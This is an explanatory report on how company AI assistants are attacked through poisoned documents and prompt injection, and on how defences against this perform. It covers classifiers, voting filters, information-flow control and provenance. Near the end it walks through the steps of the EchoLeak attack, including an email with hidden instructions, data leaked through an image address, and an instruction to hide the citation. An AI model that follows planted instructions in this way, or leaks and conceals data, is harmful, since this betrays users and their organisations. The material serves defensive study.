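Anthropic and Google already sign the intermediate reasoning of their models, so their servers can detect tampering when an application sends it back. Signing a customer's documents is harder, because the vendor didn't write them and can't tell who did. The customer would have to issue keys to its own writers or publishing systems, and keep the signatures intact through every connector and conversion.

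A company can build part of this itself, for example by using OpenAI's file attributes to record a source, an author, an approver, several dates and a hash. But a program that can upload a file can presumably enter any values for them.

### Signed falsehoods and genuine amendments

A valid signature proves who signed a text, but that person may be lying or mistaken. *Signed but Steerable* followed an earlier test by the same researchers, in which a package containing poisoned text under a valid signature passed every check. If Eve, at the jacket company in the ConfusedPilot test, signed her false sales report, it would pass too, because the record would correctly show that she wrote it and that nobody had altered it.

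The record becomes useful when the company also decides which sources to trust on which subjects. It might accept revenue figures only from the finance department, which would exclude Eve's report even if her signature was genuine. Someone has to write these rules and update them as people change jobs. The rules also don't prevent errors made by the finance department itself.

New official documents are especially hard to handle, because genuine and forged amendments both come from outside the approved list and contradict documents on it. The building-regulations thesis planted three fake amendment notices, including one that changed the minimum width of certain escape stairs from 800 to 900 millimetres. In all 18 answers, the assistant repeated the false value and said it replaced the original rule. Many answers also mentioned the old value, so the automatic scoring marked them as correct,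 although a builder would have followed the new one.

He then added a genuine 2026 amendment to the fire safety guidance and asked 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 3 correctly without the amendment, 17 with the amendment in the index but not on the manifest, and 16 with it on the manifest. The filter did not seem to hinder the use of a legitimate document that nobody had registered yet.

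But the filter had blocked the amendment's chunks. The amendment's wording reached the model through the graph descriptions, the same path the planted text had used, for 14 of the 16 questions where this could be measured. If the company closed that path, the assistant would probably return to the old rules until somebody added the amendment to the manifest. A manifest therefore needs an owner who can quickly confirm a new document with its issuer, especially when people's safety depends on it.

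Most of what a company stores has no issuer who can confirm its origin. Customers don't sign their support tickets, and a new supplier's first email comes from an address the company hasn't seen before. An accurate record would label both as unverified. The company could then let the assistant read them anyway, or exclude them and stop its support staff from using the assistant to deal with tickets.

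## The view that open writing is acceptable if content is screened

Excluding tickets from unverified customers would make a support assistant safer but much less useful. Much of a knowledge base's value comes from people who aren't appointed editors, such as a technician who adds a fix to the wiki or a customer who reports a fault the company hasn't seen before. On this view, a company should let them all write and use software to remove bad passages or make sure that good ones outweigh them.

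Email works roughly this way. Anyone can write to an employee, and a filter decides which messages reach her inbox. Software can also read every file that the invented firm saves in a day, a job that would take 25 human reviewers. The software treats insiders and outsiders alike, so in principle it could catch Eve's false sales report as well as a stranger's email. A company can screen text when it enters the index or when the assistant retrieves it. Most of the defences below screen it at retrieval.

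### Classifiers that look for instructions

An injection classifier is a model trained to estimate how likely a passage is to contain instructions aimed at an AI. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the software withholds the passage. *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) combines this estimate with the passage's relevance to the question, since an instruction can only do harm if the assistant retrieves it. The paper sets the threshold to quarantine 0.5% of clean passages in a sample. On new text, the classifier quarantined 0.59–0.65% of clean passages.

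Some classifiers react to particular words. *InjecGuard* (2024) found that leading ones had learned to treat "ignore" as a sign of an attack, even in harmless sentences, so they could flag a manual that tells engineers which warnings to ignore. The problem has since shrunk but not disappeared. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested classifiers on harmless prompts. One called Granite wrongly flagged 1.8% of prompts with one suspicious word and 10.6% of those with three, while a new classifier from the same study flagged none.

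Missed attacks are a bigger problem. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested two versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 classifier on instructions embedded in ordinary documents. The larger version missed 22% of instructions with openly harmful wording and 69% of those with innocent wording. The smaller version missed 90% and 97%, respectively. These classifiers seem to respond more to threatening language than to the presence of an instruction.

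OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, the tricks fraudsters use on people, and that classifiers usually miss these attacks. Recognizing such a message becomes "the same very difficult problem as detecting a lie", often without the context needed to judge it.

### Filters that look for odd scores and groups

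Other filters try to catch false content by comparing each passage with the rest of the search results, since text written to match one question may score far above the other results. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested a detector that measures such gaps, with its threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of clean questions. It caught 59 of the 60 cases in which the attacker's answer appeared when there was one planted passage per question, but none of the 96 when there were five. The assistant retrieved only five passages per question, so presumably the planted ones all had similar scores and left no gap to measure.

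Several planted passages create a different pattern, because they all support the same claim and their embeddings lie close together. CoordGuard, a filter described by Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, looks for such groups. For each pair of retrieved passages *i* and *j* it computes

*W*(*i*, *j*) = similarity(*i*, *j*) × the smaller of their two similarities to the question.

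If two passages have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and of 0.8 and 0.7 to the question, the pair's score is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. CoordGuard links the pairs whose scores are unusually high for that question and removes the most suspicious group.

On questions where planted text reached the model, this cut the attack success rate from 57.6% to 16.7%. But accuracy without any attack fell from 32.8% to 19.2%, because honest passages about the same subject also form groups. Most of the questions that suffered had their answer in a single set of closely related passages. A gentler setting kept accuracy at 31.5% but left the attack success rate at 33.1%. Li and colleagues note that geometry can be used to check whether passages are coordinated, but not whether they are true.

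*GuardRAG* (2026), which also removes suspicious groups, reports the same problem with honest documents that agree. It adds that a few planted documents may not form a recognizable group.

Checking whether text reads naturally is not an adequate screen. *TriShieldRAG* reports that a filter of this type did worse than chance on PoisonedRAG's planted passages, which a language model had written fluently.

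### Letting passages vote

If the software can't identify the bad passage, it can try to limit that passage's influence. *ShieldRAG* (2026) describes how an earlier defence, RobustRAG, does this. The model answers the question from each passage separately, and the software then combines the answers. A false passage can make the answer based on it wrong but can't affect how the model reads the other passages.

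Suppose a customer asks how long a product's warranty lasts. The right answer is two years, but the attacker wants the assistant to say five. The assistant retrieves the five highest-ranked pages. Without an attack, these are, in order, the product page, a repair guide, the sales FAQ, the official warranty terms and a returns form. The repair guide and the returns form don't mention the warranty's length. Each page the attacker plants ranks above all the genuine ones and pushes the lowest-ranked genuine page off the list.

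| Planted pages among the five | Votes for two years | Votes for five years | No answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | Two years |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | Two years |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Tie |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | Five years |

The company may have 100,000 genuine pages, but only five count toward the answer. The second planted page adds support for the attacker's version and displaces the official warranty terms from those five. This is enough to tie the attacker's version with the correct one, even though planted pages are still a minority of the five.

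Experiments show a similar decline. Li and colleagues tested RobustRAG and a related method with five retrieved passages. The attack success rate was 23% with one planted passage, 52% with two and 59% with three. In a separate test without a defence, it was 48% with one and 58% with three. Voting therefore helped a great deal against one planted passage but apparently not at all against three. When there was no attack, voting reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 21.6%.

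Some methods compare passages without asking for separate answers. One defence described in *InceptionRAG* (2026) uses a model to find passages that contradict each other, then keeps the largest set with no contradictions. In the warranty example with three planted pages, that set would include all three and the repair guide.

### Several models reading the same passages

*TriShieldRAG* replaced votes among passages with votes among models. Its last stage gives the same passages to Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2 and accepts an answer if at least two agree. The first stage screens each document for suspicious features. The second ranks passages by a trust score, calculated as

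0.45 × source + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance.

Consistency here means how much vocabulary a passage shares with the others.

The whole system cut the attack success rate from 79% to 1% on 100 questions from Natural Questions, a public set based on Google searches. Nearly all of that reduction came from the first stage, which detected a feature of the published attack. When the researchers changed the formatting of the planted documents but not the false passages, all 500 documents got through the first stage. The attack then succeeded on 62% of questions with the full defence and 56% with no defence. On HotpotQA, it succeeded on 85% with the full defence and 86% with none.

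The later stages made things worse on Natural Questions. Planted passages that support one claim share a lot of vocabulary, so they looked consistent. On that collection, they looked more consistent than genuine passages once they made up about 21% of the results, rather than the 50% the researchers had expected. If the three models disagreed, the system dropped the least trusted passages and tried again, but by then these were often the genuine ones. This happened even though the test had labelled the planted documents as untrusted, an advantage a real company wouldn't have.

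The researchers also fixed the number of planted passages among the five and recorded how often the models agreed.

| Planted passages | Attack success rate | Average agreement (1 = unanimous) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The three models agreed most when the system was almost always wrong. They came from different companies, but they had all read the same false passages. A user who took their agreement as a sign of reliability would have been most confident in the worst answers. Even with no planted text, the retry step threw away a clean document on 11 of the 100 questions, mostly because the models had phrased the same fact differently.

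### TRIS and the model's own knowledge

*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines filters that depend on different evidence. The system starts with the 50 best matches for a question. The first layer sorts these into three clusters, using a different embedding model from the one used for search, and keeps the largest cluster. Next, a structural filter checks for a pattern that published attacks use to rank highly. In the last layer, a language model answers the question from its own knowledge, and the software drops passages that strongly contradict that answer. The recommended setting uses this slower check only when the first two layers disagree.

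TRIS cut the attack success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS MARCO, a collection of web searches. Accuracy under attack recovered to within 2 to 16 percentage points of its normal level. As with *TriShieldRAG*, one filter accounted for most of the reduction. The structural filter alone cut the rate on Natural Questions to 4%.

When the researchers reworded the planted text to avoid the pattern, attacks succeeded 32% of the time against the first two layers. Running the knowledge check every time reduced that to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. TRIS also needs a long list of results. With only five passages to sort, the clustering became unreliable and attacks succeeded at least 85% of the time.

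The researchers also asked 10 questions about events after the model's training had ended, and the knowledge check abstained on all of them. Abstaining was safe because it kept every clean document, but the check would presumably also abstain on most questions about a company's private policies.

### A guarantee that needs an honest majority

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-step defence that measures how each passage affects a separate model that the attacker can't access.

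1. The model processes the question alone, then the question with each of the ten retrieved passages. The change in its internal numbers represents that passage's effect.
2. The software limits unusually large effects and subtracts the average of all ten, which removes what the passages have in common because they share a topic.
3. It finds the geometric median of what remains, the point with the smallest total distance to all ten. A few extreme passages can't move this point far.
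4. It scores each passage by how far its direction differs from the median's and from its nearest neighbours', and keeps at most the five closest to the consensus.

RAGSentinel treats planted passages as outliers, while CoordGuard looks for them in the group of passages most similar to one another. Which assumption is right depends on how many planted passages the search returns.

With one planted passage among the ten, RAGSentinel kept the attack success rate at or below 11% across three models, three question sets and three attacks. In a further test on one of the models, the rate stayed below 14% with two planted passages. With four or five, the attacker's answer became more common than the correct one. Discarding half the passages can also lower accuracy when there is no attack. Accuracy fell from 76% to 61% for Llama 3.1 on HotpotQA, though it didn't fall for another model on MS MARCO.

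Quan and colleagues prove that RAGSentinel removes every planted passage under certain conditions. Planted passages must be fewer than half of those retrieved, honest passages must have similar effects, and the planted ones must stand clearly apart. One of the exact requirements is

*r* > *k*Δ / (*k* − 2*k*′),

where *k* is the number of passages, *k*′ the number planted, Δ the largest distance between the effects of any two honest passages, and *r* the distance of the honest passages' average from zero after step 2.

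With one planted passage among ten, the right-hand side is 1.25Δ. Let *D* be the distance between the planted passage and the centre of the honest ones. Step 2 subtracts the average of all ten, which lies a tenth of the way from that centre to the planted passage, so *r* is at most *D*/10. *D* must therefore exceed 12.5Δ, which means the planted passage must be more than twelve times as far from the honest centre as the two most different honest passages are from each other. Real planted text probably rarely stands out that much, so the experiments are better evidence for RAGSentinel than the theorem is. Quan and colleagues advise companies to combine RAGSentinel with controls on who can write to the knowledge base.

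### What a falling attack success rate can hide

A defence can stop some attacks but cause new errors on other questions. To measure both effects, Dahal and Xiong recorded four answers to each question, with and without the defence, both when text had been planted and when it had not. The net benefit is *P* − *J*, where *P* is the share of questions where the defence removes the attacker's answer and *J* is the share where it introduces that answer.

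In one test, an adapted version of TrustRAG, which filters clusters of passages and then compares the rest with the model's own knowledge, did not reduce the number of successful attacks. The test used 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage for each. TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses but introduced it into 20 others, so the total stayed at 60. Counting only the prevented attacks would have made TrustRAG appear to stop a third of them.

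Because that count used exact text matching, Dahal and Xiong also read all 40 changed responses. They confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions but only 6 of the 20 new errors. In the other 14 supposed errors, the model had mentioned the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting it. A language model acting as judge found that 35 responses endorsed the false answer without TrustRAG and 11 with it. Exact matching, the usual measure, had hidden this benefit. A simple instruction to be careful with unreliable evidence raised the number of endorsements from 35 to 61.

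The effect on ordinary questions is less clear. With no planted text, a voting method adapted from RobustRAG kept 56 and lost 17 of the Natural Questions answers that the judge had rated correct without the defence. For TrustRAG, the judge reached no verdict on whether 139 of 200 answers were correct. These figures are rough because human reviewers agreed with the judge on correctness only about half the time, counting its undecided cases as disagreements.

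Dahal and Xiong also tested passages meant to mislead only when combined with genuine ones. Suppose a real travel policy lets staff in category B fly business class, and someone plants a list that wrongly puts the sales team in category B. The list doesn't contradict the policy. A system that answers from each passage separately wouldn't produce the false answer, but it also couldn't answer legitimate questions that require combining passages.

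Such attacks were hard to carry out. Of 311 attempts, 27 produced the attacker's answer, and only 7 of those needed both the planted and the genuine passage. With a larger model, no successful attempt needed both. The results are reassuring about this attack, but a defence that checks passages one at a time would have no obvious way to catch those seven attacks.

### A false policy with no instruction in it

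The hardest test for screening is a well-written page with one wrong fact. *MIRAGE* (2026) builds test passages like this by making small factual changes to genuine text and keeping the tone neutral. In a company, such a page might give parental leave as 12 weeks when the policy allows 16.

Such a page contains no instructions for a classifier to detect, and one page doesn't form a suspicious group. Comparing embeddings is unlikely to help either. *TriShieldRAG* cites an experiment in which changing one figure in a document left its embedding more than 0.999 similar to the original.

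The remaining option is to compare the page with other documents. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches collections of policies for contradictions. Checking every pair of clauses is slow, since 1,700 clauses make more than 1.4 million pairs. Instead, a language model adds a sentence to each clause explaining what it does and whom it covers, and the system uses theết result to retrieve the 25 clauses most likely to conflict with that clause. A small model screens these pairs, and a stronger one reads each remaining pair with the five clauses before and after, because an apparent conflict is often a rule and its exception.

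The researchers added 100 conflicting clauses to a local government's personnel policies. With GPT-5.1 as the stronger model, CLASH found 76 of them and raised 5 false alarms. Without the surrounding clauses, it found 81 but raised 29 false alarms. The models tested caught 82–94% of conflicts within one document but only 55–59% of conflicts between two. A false policy saved as a separate file would therefore have gone undetected fairly often, though newer models may do better.

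CLASH also found five existing contradictions, three in a university's regulations and two in a US federal personnel manual. Companies have many non-malicious conflicts like these. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants that search company documents, includes questions where a newer document replaces facts in an older one. An alert shows an editor that two pages disagree, but she still has to find out which is right. As He notes in the thesis on building regulations, defences that weigh retrieved sources against one another don't check them against an authoritative table of values.

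| Defence | Information it needs | Can it catch the false leave policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction classifier | The wording of the page | No |
| Group filter | Several planted pages | Not if there is only one |
| Vote or consensus | Several honest pages with the right figure | Yes, while they outnumber the planted ones |
| Model's own knowledge | Training data that covers the policy | Rarely |
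| Contradiction check | A genuine page on the same subject | Often, but it can't tell which page is wrong |
| Comparison with an approved record | A correct, current figure | Yes, if someone maintains the record |

If the company has never written down its leave policy, every method in the table fails.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose the invented firm's staff ask 1,000 questions a day and the assistant retrieves 20 passages for each. A filter that wrongly withholds 0.6% of clean passages, about the rate in *SearchInject*, would withhold 120 a day. If it also caught 8 of 10 planted passages retrieved that day, only one alarm in 16 would be real. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) also makes the general point that a detector needs a very low false-alarm rate to be usable, because harmless text far outnumbers attacks.

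The firm then has to decide how to respond to an alarm. Withholding the passage is quick, but it may be the only one with the answer, and the employee won't know that it's missing. Having a person review all 128 alarms, at two minutes each, would take more than four hours a day. A second model could check them more cheaply, though it may miss the same attacks as the first.

A contradiction check produces fewer alarms because it can run once, when someone saves a page. In the local government test, 76 of 81 alarms were real, but the proportion was that high only because the researchers had planted 100 contradictions. A similar collection with two false clauses might produce the same five false alarms and one or two real ones.

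## The view that the effects of retrieved text must be limited

Every screen in the tests above missed some planted text, and an attacker who fails can try again. On this view, a company should assume that hostile text will sometimes reach the model, and build the assistant so that the text can't do serious harm.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) collects evidence for that assumption. One team attacked twelve published defences that train the model or filter its input. Most were originally reported to stop almost all attacks, but when the team adapted its attacks to them, most failed more than 90% of the time. Hidden-instruction attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time when the attacker had one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Newer models may resist better, but an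 attacker can keep trying by sending more emails at almost no cost.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives designers the rule of thumb that a model's mistake or an attacker's instruction can cause an agent to do anything it can do for its user.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", writes that an agent is exposed to data theft if it can read private data, reads text that an attacker could have written, and can communicate with the outside world. A single email tool can provide all three. A link or an image can be enough to send data out, because a web address can carry data to the server it names. In the Slack AI test, the private channel held the key, a public post supplied the instruction, and a link carried the key out.

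Willison argues that users who combine tools can stay safe only by avoiding this combination. He distrusts products advertised as catching 95% of attacks, since an attacker will look for the other 5%. Willison (2025) adds that the ability to send data out is generally the easiest part to remove, and vendors have mostly fixed their products that way. Removing it would also suit the invented firm's accounts department. The assistant needs outside mail to read invoices and private data to help with them, but clerks could still use it to find and summarize things if it couldn't send messages or display outside links and images.

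The three-part condition covers only data theft, however. An agent that cannot send data out can still delete a folder or change a supplier's record because of instructions in a stranger's email. Some agents also need all three abilities. An agent that replies to customers has to read their messages, look up their accounts and write back.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control lets an agent have all these abilities but restricts how it combines them. When a passage enters a session, the software labels it as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Text that fools the model doesn't change these labels. The session takes on the lowest trust level of anything the model has read, much as in Biba's low-water mark policy, and its list of permitted readers shrinks to the people who may read everything the model has read. Before each action, a separate program compares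 the session's labels with the rule for that action, then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, write ⊔ for combining two labels. With T for trusted and U for untrusted,

T ⊔ U = U.

For readers, combining means keeping only the names on both lists:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

Suppose an accounts clerk asks the assistant to deal with an invoice. The firm lets the assistant make payments only from a trusted session, and send messages only to people who are allowed to read everything in the session.

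| What has happened | Trust | Permitted readers | Can it pay? | Can it email the supplier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk has made her request | Trusted | Anyone | Yes | Yes |
| The assistant has read the approved supplier record | Trusted | 12 accounts staff | Yes | No |
| The assistant has read the supplier's email | Untrusted | 12 accounts staff | No | No |

An assistant can make the payment and then open the email without anyone's approval, but if it opens the email first, it needs approval to make the payment.

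The rule for messages is strict. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser one, which allows a message if the session is trusted or if the recipients may read the data. Under that rule, the assistant could email the supplier after the second step, since no outsider's text could have prompted the message. It would still need approval after the third step.

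### FIDES and CaMeL

With labels alone, one email can block most of what an agent does for the rest of a session. FIDES, the Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues describe, avoids much of this by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. The planner sees a name such as "email 1", which it can pass to a tool that forwards the email. If the task needs a summary, a second, quarantined model with no tools reads the email, and the software stores the summary under another name.

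Some plans depend on what an email contains, for example whether it asks for a meeting. The planner can send the quarantined model a yes-or-no question about the email. A hidden instruction might make the answer wrong, but a yes or no cannot carry a new instruction. The planner can also read the whole email, but restrictions then apply.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL separates planning from reading more rigidly. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how a privileged model writes a plan from the user's request alone, while a quarantined model handles outside data. An interpreter carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks every tool call against the company's policies.

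### The price in unfinished tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. The table gives the results with GPT-4o. The attack counts leave out cases that the researchers read and judged to be harmless or wrongly scored.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office tasks done | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
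| Ordinary, no policies | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policies alone stopped the attacks, and hiding untrusted text recovered part of the lost work. Without policies, FIDES still let 21 attacks through because nothing prevented the planner from reading a hidden email and acting on it. Some of the remaining loss occurred because GPT-4o mixed up the names of hidden texts. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, raised the travel score from 41% to 68%. Other losses were deliberate, since many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policies are designed to prevent.

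CaMeL's developers reported a smaller loss. According to Narisetty and colleagues, it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as much text. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a less favourable independent test, on the banking tasks alone. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished but completed only 18 of 48 ordinary runs (37.5%), about half its rate with the policies off. The banking tasks are unusually hard for this approach, so both results may be right. The loss at a given company will depend heavily on how often its staff ask an agent to act on what somebody else has written.

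Labels can also miss information that an agent reveals through its choices. If an agent emails an outsider only when an account holds more than £10,000, the email reveals that the balance is above that amount, even if the text doesn't mention it. CaMeL catches the simple version of this leak, but Garby and colleagues found a variant that it misses. They also showed that the way CaMeL retries failed plans could reveal a secret one bit at a time. FIDES does not try to prevent such leaks, because doing so would block too much ordinary work. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, likewise lets untrusted data influence which branch of a plan runs.

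Narisetty and colleagues add that researchers have tested these systems mostly against fixed sets of attacks, the same method that once made filters look strong. They tried an adaptive attack on Progent, a related system that checks each tool call against a list of rules. Progent had cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one hand-written attack on one small model.

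### Fewer requests for approval

A system that asks the user whenever its labels forbid an action could move the problem to the user. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent and pay less attention as the requests increase.

Kolluri and colleagues think this makes the usual comparison unfair. An unprotected agent looks more capable partly because the benchmark lets it act freely, whereas a careful company would make it get approval before every important action. They therefore count the approvals an agent needs. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES but takes the security policies into account when it plans. It needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES on AgentDojo. It can also prompt the user to vouch for a text instead of approving an action. If a colleague emails a list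 of ten jobs, the user approves the email once rather than each job, which saves time but makes safety depend on her having read the email properly.

Flowsh applies labels to the command line, where an agent can run almost any program and nobody can reliably predict what a command will do. It tracks which files and websites each command reads, holds back changes to files until it has checked them, and stores the labels with the files for later sessions. Flowsh was compared with a permissive sandbox (a closed-off area for running programs) that required approval for every action it couldn't guarantee to be safe. Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed office-type task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. In a separate test without approvals, none of the attacks succeeded.

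Restrictive labels still spread. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of agents that passed data to one another, to test how much a better arrangement of the agents could help. Connecting agents directly and giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them both helped, but no arrangement prevented the loss altogether. The simulation used no language models, so its percentages are weak evidence about real assistants. Still, its conclusion that someone must sometimes approve relaxing a label seems sound.

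Products have begun to include these ideas. In May, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers. GitHub's command-line assistant also has experimental support for it. By default, the toolkit treats data from unlabeled sources as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets to label one source can lose the protection without warning. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse that default.

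### Data that every participant may see

*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, a Microsoft paper by Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), shows that data can be stolen even when an agent doesn't act alone, because a person can approve a leak without noticing it. In the paper's example, Bob, who can't read Alice's files, emails her to suggest a meeting. Hidden text in the email instructs her assistant to look up a project's revenue and propose a date that matches the figure. When Alice asks for a draft reply, the assistant finds that the revenue is $7 million and suggests 7 May. Alice sees an ordinary date and sends the message.

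The same trick works in a shared document. Bob hides an instruction in the text, Alice asks the assistant to improve the draft, and the assistant adds something from her private files that Bob can read later. A filter on outgoing text would be unlikely to catch either leak. Bhatt and colleagues argue that CaMeL wouldn't stop the email attack, because looking up information and drafting a reply is the plan Alice asked for. They report no success rates, so the examples show that such leaks are possible but not how often the attacks would succeed.

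Ordinary permission checks consider only the person asking. The proposed remedy also checks the permissions of everyone who will receive the reply. When Alice replies to Bob, the assistant may use only material that both of them are allowed to read, and anyone copied in must be allowed to read it too. The software applies this rule before the model reads anything, so the revenue figure never reaches the draft unless Alice expressly agrees.

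The rule also prevents accidents. In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to answer his unanswered mail. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't supposed to know the figures yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers are

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

and the agent can't reply to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco in, it could.

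Replies to outsiders would be affected most, since a customer or supplier is allowed to read almost none of the company's documents. The assistant would have to either limit its drafts largely to what the correspondence already contains or keep asking for consent. Microsoft applies a version of the principle in Copilot Tuning, a separate product from the assistant that drafts Alice's email. Copilot Tuning trains models on a company's own documents, and a user gets access to such a model only if she is allowed to read every document used to train it.

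### Harm that comes through the answer

The main objection to this view is that a false answer can do harm without any forbidden action. A planted page that gives customers 90 days to claim a refund, when the real limit is 30, can mislead a support agent just as the false warranty page did. A technician can be injured after believing a page that lists a machine as safe to open one minute after shutdown, when it needs ten. No data leaves the company in either case, and the assistant doesn't call a dangerous tool. The participant rule doesn't help either, because everyone involved is allowed to read the page.

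Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary, even while FIDES keeps the planner safe. Their count of zero successful attacks excludes attacks that only changed the wording of an answer. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026), which gives a web agent only answers of a fixed type, also treats corrupted values as a separate line of attack. Restricting the type does not stop a forged account number, which has the same format as a real one.

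A false value can also cause an action, as happened with an agent that Garby and colleagues built. The agent completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policies, partly because its plans could mark a particular piece of untrusted text as acceptable. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had told the agent to read a file and follow the payment instructions in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Garby and colleagues call such cases the "semantic limit" of information-flow defences, because only someone who understood the file could see that the payment was wrong. The forged letter about a supplier's bank details is the same kind of attack.

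Microsoft advises developers to do without FIDES if the worst case is "a wrong answer, not a wrong action". That is reasonable advice about FIDES, but a wrong answer could still harm the technician if he or she acts on it.

### Answers from trusted sources only

Defenders of this view can reply that an answer may also count as an action. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless by default but note that the software can check them against a policy, just as it checks tool calls. A company could therefore require answers about refunds or machine safety to draw only on trusted text.

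Their paper offers a suitable label. The software can label each text with a list of everyone who could have written it, rather than as trusted or untrusted, and merge the lists when it combines texts. At the invented firm, a page in the policy library has eight possible writers and a company-wide file has 1,500. An answer based on both has 1,500, since they include the eight. A rule that limits refund answers to text only those eight could have written would exclude a false page that a warehouse worker had saved elsewhere. The software should apply the rule before the model reads anything, because afterwards it can only withhold the answer.

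This reply is good, but it depends mostly on the controls on writing and provenance, because the labels have to be right. Labels can easily be too generous. For example, GitHub's experimental labels mark files and issues from private repositories as trusted, which makes sense as a defense against outsiders but also covers anything a dishonest employee writes there.

Somebody also has to decide which questions are high-stakes. A question about refunds is easy to recognize, but "how long does the press take to cool?" may look trivial even though a wrong answer could get someone burned. Some important questions also have no trusted source. If a customer says that a support agent promised her a refund last week, the only record the assistant can check is the ticket, half of which she wrote.

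## Can outsiders write into company assistants?

Anyone can email the accounts department of the invented firm, but an attack succeeds only if the assistant retrieves the message, the model treats it as true or follows its instructions, and harm results. The five views differ on the step at which a stranger's attempt is likely to fail.

| View | Prediction about outsiders |
|---|---|
| Permissions and trust in staff are enough | A serious attack will need an account or a break-in |
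| Control writing before indexing | Outsiders will get in through channels that nobody reviews, and not through the official library |
| Verify every origin | The company's systems will have a record that the text came from outside, but the assistant won't use it |
| Screen the content | Classifiers will stop most hidden instructions before the model reads them |
| Limit the effects | Some instructions will always get through, and the damage will depend on what the assistant can do next |

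One successful attack by a stranger without an account is enough to refute the prediction about accounts. The prediction about classifiers is harder to test because checking the word "most" requires counting failed attacks as well as successful ones.

### Email: EchoLeak

In June 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of the startup Aim Security, published an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that required only an employee's email address. The team named it EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how it worked. Zero-click means the victim doesn't have to open or click anything the attacker sent.

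1. A stranger emails an employee. The message contains instructions but reads like business correspondence.
2. Days later, perhaps, the employee asks Copilot a question about her work. Copilot retrieves part of the email along with internal documents.
3. The model follows the instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information in front of it and writes that into the web address of an image.
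4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, and the request carries the information to the attacker's server.

The employee has to use Copilot, but *EchoLeak*, a George Washington University case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), assumes only that she does so occasionally, for ordinary tasks such as summarizing recent mail. The attacker has no account and can't query Copilot directly.

Microsoft had a defense against each of these steps, but all of them failed. A classifier that checked incoming text for hidden instructions let the email through. A filter removed outside links from answers, but it recognized only some ways of writing a link. The browser would load images only from an approved list of sites, but the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request, so a Microsoft server forwarded the stolen data. The email also included an instruction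 not to refer to it, and Copilot left it out of its citations, just as it had left out Eve's report in the ConfusedPilot tests. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have noticed at most what looked like a broken link or image.

Permissions did limit the loss. Copilot could leak only what was in the conversation, which Ravia lists as the chat history, the documents it had retrieved and details such as the names of the user and the company. It retrieved documents with the employee's access, so an attacker would have learned far more from a finance director than from a warehouse worker. A company that had removed unnecessary permissions would have lost less, but the attack would still have worked.

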